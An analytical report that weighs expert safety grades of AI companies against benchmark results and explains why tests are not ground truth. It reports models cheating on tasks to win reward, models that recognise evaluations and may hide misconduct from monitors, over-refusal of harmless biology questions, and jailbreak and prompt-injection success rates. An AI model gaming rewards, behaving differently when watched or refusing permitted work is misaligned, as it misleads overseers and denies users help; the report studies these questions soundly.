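HELM Safety tested one model's answers, while the panel graded the whole company and gave it an F for both Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. These are very different meanings of safety, because a model can refuse every harmful request while its maker publishes no plan for managing severe risks. Even within the index, the tests used Qwen3.6 Max Preview, but the sheets on risk assessment and privacy refer to Qwen 3.5 Max. The dates of the two results are close, since the institute retrieved the HELM scores on 31 May.

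The panel also had the test results, which helped Alibaba's rating. Its C- in Current Harms supplied about a third of its overall score. If panellists had ignored the tests and given Alibaba a zero in that domain, its overall score would have fallen from 0.87 to a little under 0.6, between xAI and DeepSeek. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore arises because Alibaba had good evidence in one domain and poor or missing evidence in the other five.

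Test recognition is harder to rule out. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench both date from 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train models on similar questions. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that a related Alibaba model, Qwen3-VL, gave safe responses only about 60% of the time in one adversarial test with images. Although the model and the kind of attack were different, this suggests that the 0.98 score is weak evidence of how well Alibaba's models resist a determined attacker. Exposure hardly matters, because HELM gives every model the same questions.

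A hospital that wants an assistant to refuse harmful requests should give the test result more weight than the D-, and then run harder tests. A regulator deciding which company to inspect has good reason to give the D- more weight.

Google DeepMind shows the opposite disagreement, with a fairly good grade but bad test results. The grade again covers a company, while the tests cover models. But FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that the panel reviewed, less than two months after the panel received its files, so a difference in date or model cannot explain that result. It could partly explain the CheatBench and Gray Swan figures for later models.

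Differences in what "safety" means explain more of the disagreement. Much of Google's score comes from its safety framework and from Information Sharing, where it has a B-. Even in Current Harms, the panel gave Google credit for strong watermarking, which doesn't stop anyone from misusing a model.

The panel had some warning, because its file included the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. On the test of hazardous virology questions, where lower scores are safer, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. Panellists still gave Google the same grade as OpenAI in Current Harms. Gemini would have looked safer if it had recognised that it was being tested, so test recognition is unlikely to explain its high score. FAR.AI's test treated all four models alike, so their exposure did not differ.

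Some of the disagreement remains after all six questions. The panel's C may be a fair grade for Google's policies and disclosure, but it is a poor guide to how well Gemini 3.1 Pro resists misuse. XSafeAI's results support this, with Gemini 3 Pro also at about 60% on the image test. For a buyer worried about misuse, the tests are more trustworthy here than the panel's grade, especially since several testers using different methods found similar weaknesses.

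### Why a test is not ground truth

When expert ratings and an objective indicator disagree, the error may be in the indicator. A test produces a number without relying on anyone's opinion, but people still have to collect, score and average the results, and the index's own sheets show how much can go wrong in those steps.

Google's score in the HELM Safety table is one example. The published average is 0.87, but the five scores behind it (0.87, 0.93, 0.00, 0.94 and 0.75) average 0.70. The other four average 0.87 without the zero, so it was apparently left out. This may well have been right. The zero is for the social bias test, which accepts only exact matches, and even random guessing should score above zero, so Gemini may have answered in the wrong format. But leaving it out moves Google from seventh to joint fourth among the eight companies.

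Google's overall AIR-Bench score is 0.77, although its scores for the test's four areas of risk all lie between 0.81 and 0.85. An average cannot be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different version.

Alibaba's dashboard score of 56.3 is the average of five tests instead of six, because its model had no result for resisting attacks on agents. The model would have needed a score below 64.5 on that test to stay ahead of Google, and only Anthropic and OpenAI scored that low. Leaving out the test may therefore have put Alibaba a place or two too high.

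A high refusal rate can also hide a serious fault, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may refuse harmless ones too. A hospital could hardly use an assistant that refused most ordinary questions about viruses. Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* tested models on requests about biological research. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests, so a test using only those requests would rate all nine as safe. But the share of harmless requests they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

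Z.ai's model may have a similar problem. It scored best of the eight models on AIR-Bench, which rewards refusals, and worst on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that tests for excessive caution. Too many refusals could produce this pattern, but they would not explain why the model also came last on a set of plainly dangerous requests.

Tests lose value as models improve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* marks that test as saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. The test has 450 questions, so the difference between scores of 0.94 and 0.96 is nine answers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that fixed tests age quickly because attackers keep finding new methods. In their public competition, success rates for prompt injections on 13 models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. In Gray Swan's tracker, the rate reached 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron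 3.5 Super VL. The two sources differ in their models, attacks and ways of counting successes, and nobody can say which rate is "true" without specifying who is attacking and how often they try.

Companies that test AI models may have conflicts of interest. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also helped Dziemian and Lin write up the prompt-injection competition. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and an OpenAI model had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tracker. That doesn't make the result wrong, and Nvidia, which helped Gray Swan develop the tracker's 12 newest tests, had the model with the worst prompt-injection result on Fakti.bg's list.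 Still, readers who worry about the Future of Life Institute's campaigns have reason to ask the same questions about testers.

Models' ability to recognise tests is a deeper problem, because more questions and better scoring cannot solve it. Li and colleagues found that newer models tend to be better at spotting tests. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude* reports that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Opus 4.5 found it safer than earlier models but noted that it tended to recognise evaluations. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may accidentally teach models to hide their misconduct. "They are aware that they're being monitored," he said, adding that evading the monitors can be the easiest way to earn a reward.

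If that is right, low rates of cheating are harder to interpret than high ones. Grok's 78% shows that the model cheats often, even if it suspects a test. Claude's 11% could mean that it rarely cheats, or that it sometimes realises someone is watching. Recognition would have to change Claude's behaviour a great deal to explain such a large gap, but nobody has ruled that out. Mazeika also said that simple instructions, such as telling a model to do its own work, can sometimes reduce cheating, so the published rate may overstate cheating for a customer who sets up the product carefully.

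Even a perfect test would measure only one part of safety. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed look only for predefined risks, and few people had thought to list the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that improving a model in one respect can make it worse in another. For instance, greater safety can reduce accuracy, and better privacy can reduce fairness. If an assistant becomes better at refusing dangerous requests but worse at calculating drug doses, a refusal test will record only the improvement.

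Tests are better evidence that a system can fail than that it is safe. FAR.AI defeated Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300, and that result stands however highly experts rate Google. Claude Fable 5 withstood the same attacks, but this shows only that those attackers failed with those methods and that budget. An expert who knows of a better attack may still be right to distrust the model.

### Different meanings of trust

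In August 2026, the news site Cybernews put Anthropic 70th in a trust ranking. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had ranked the company first. This large difference is not necessarily alarming, because people can mean very different things by trust and the two rankings may not measure the same thing.

Privacy is one example of how easily the order can change. Since August 2025, Anthropic has trained its models on conversations from its consumer plans unless the customer opts out. It also does not release the weights of its best models. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral train on users' data by default too (Mistral exempts its business customers), but customers can avoid this by running the companies' open-weight models on their own computers. A ranking that defined trust as control over one's own data could reasonably put all three ahead of Anthropic, although the index, which includes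 privacy as only one of 37 indicators, places them well below it.

A hospital that must keep patient records on its own machines would have to rule out Anthropic's best models before comparing safety grades.
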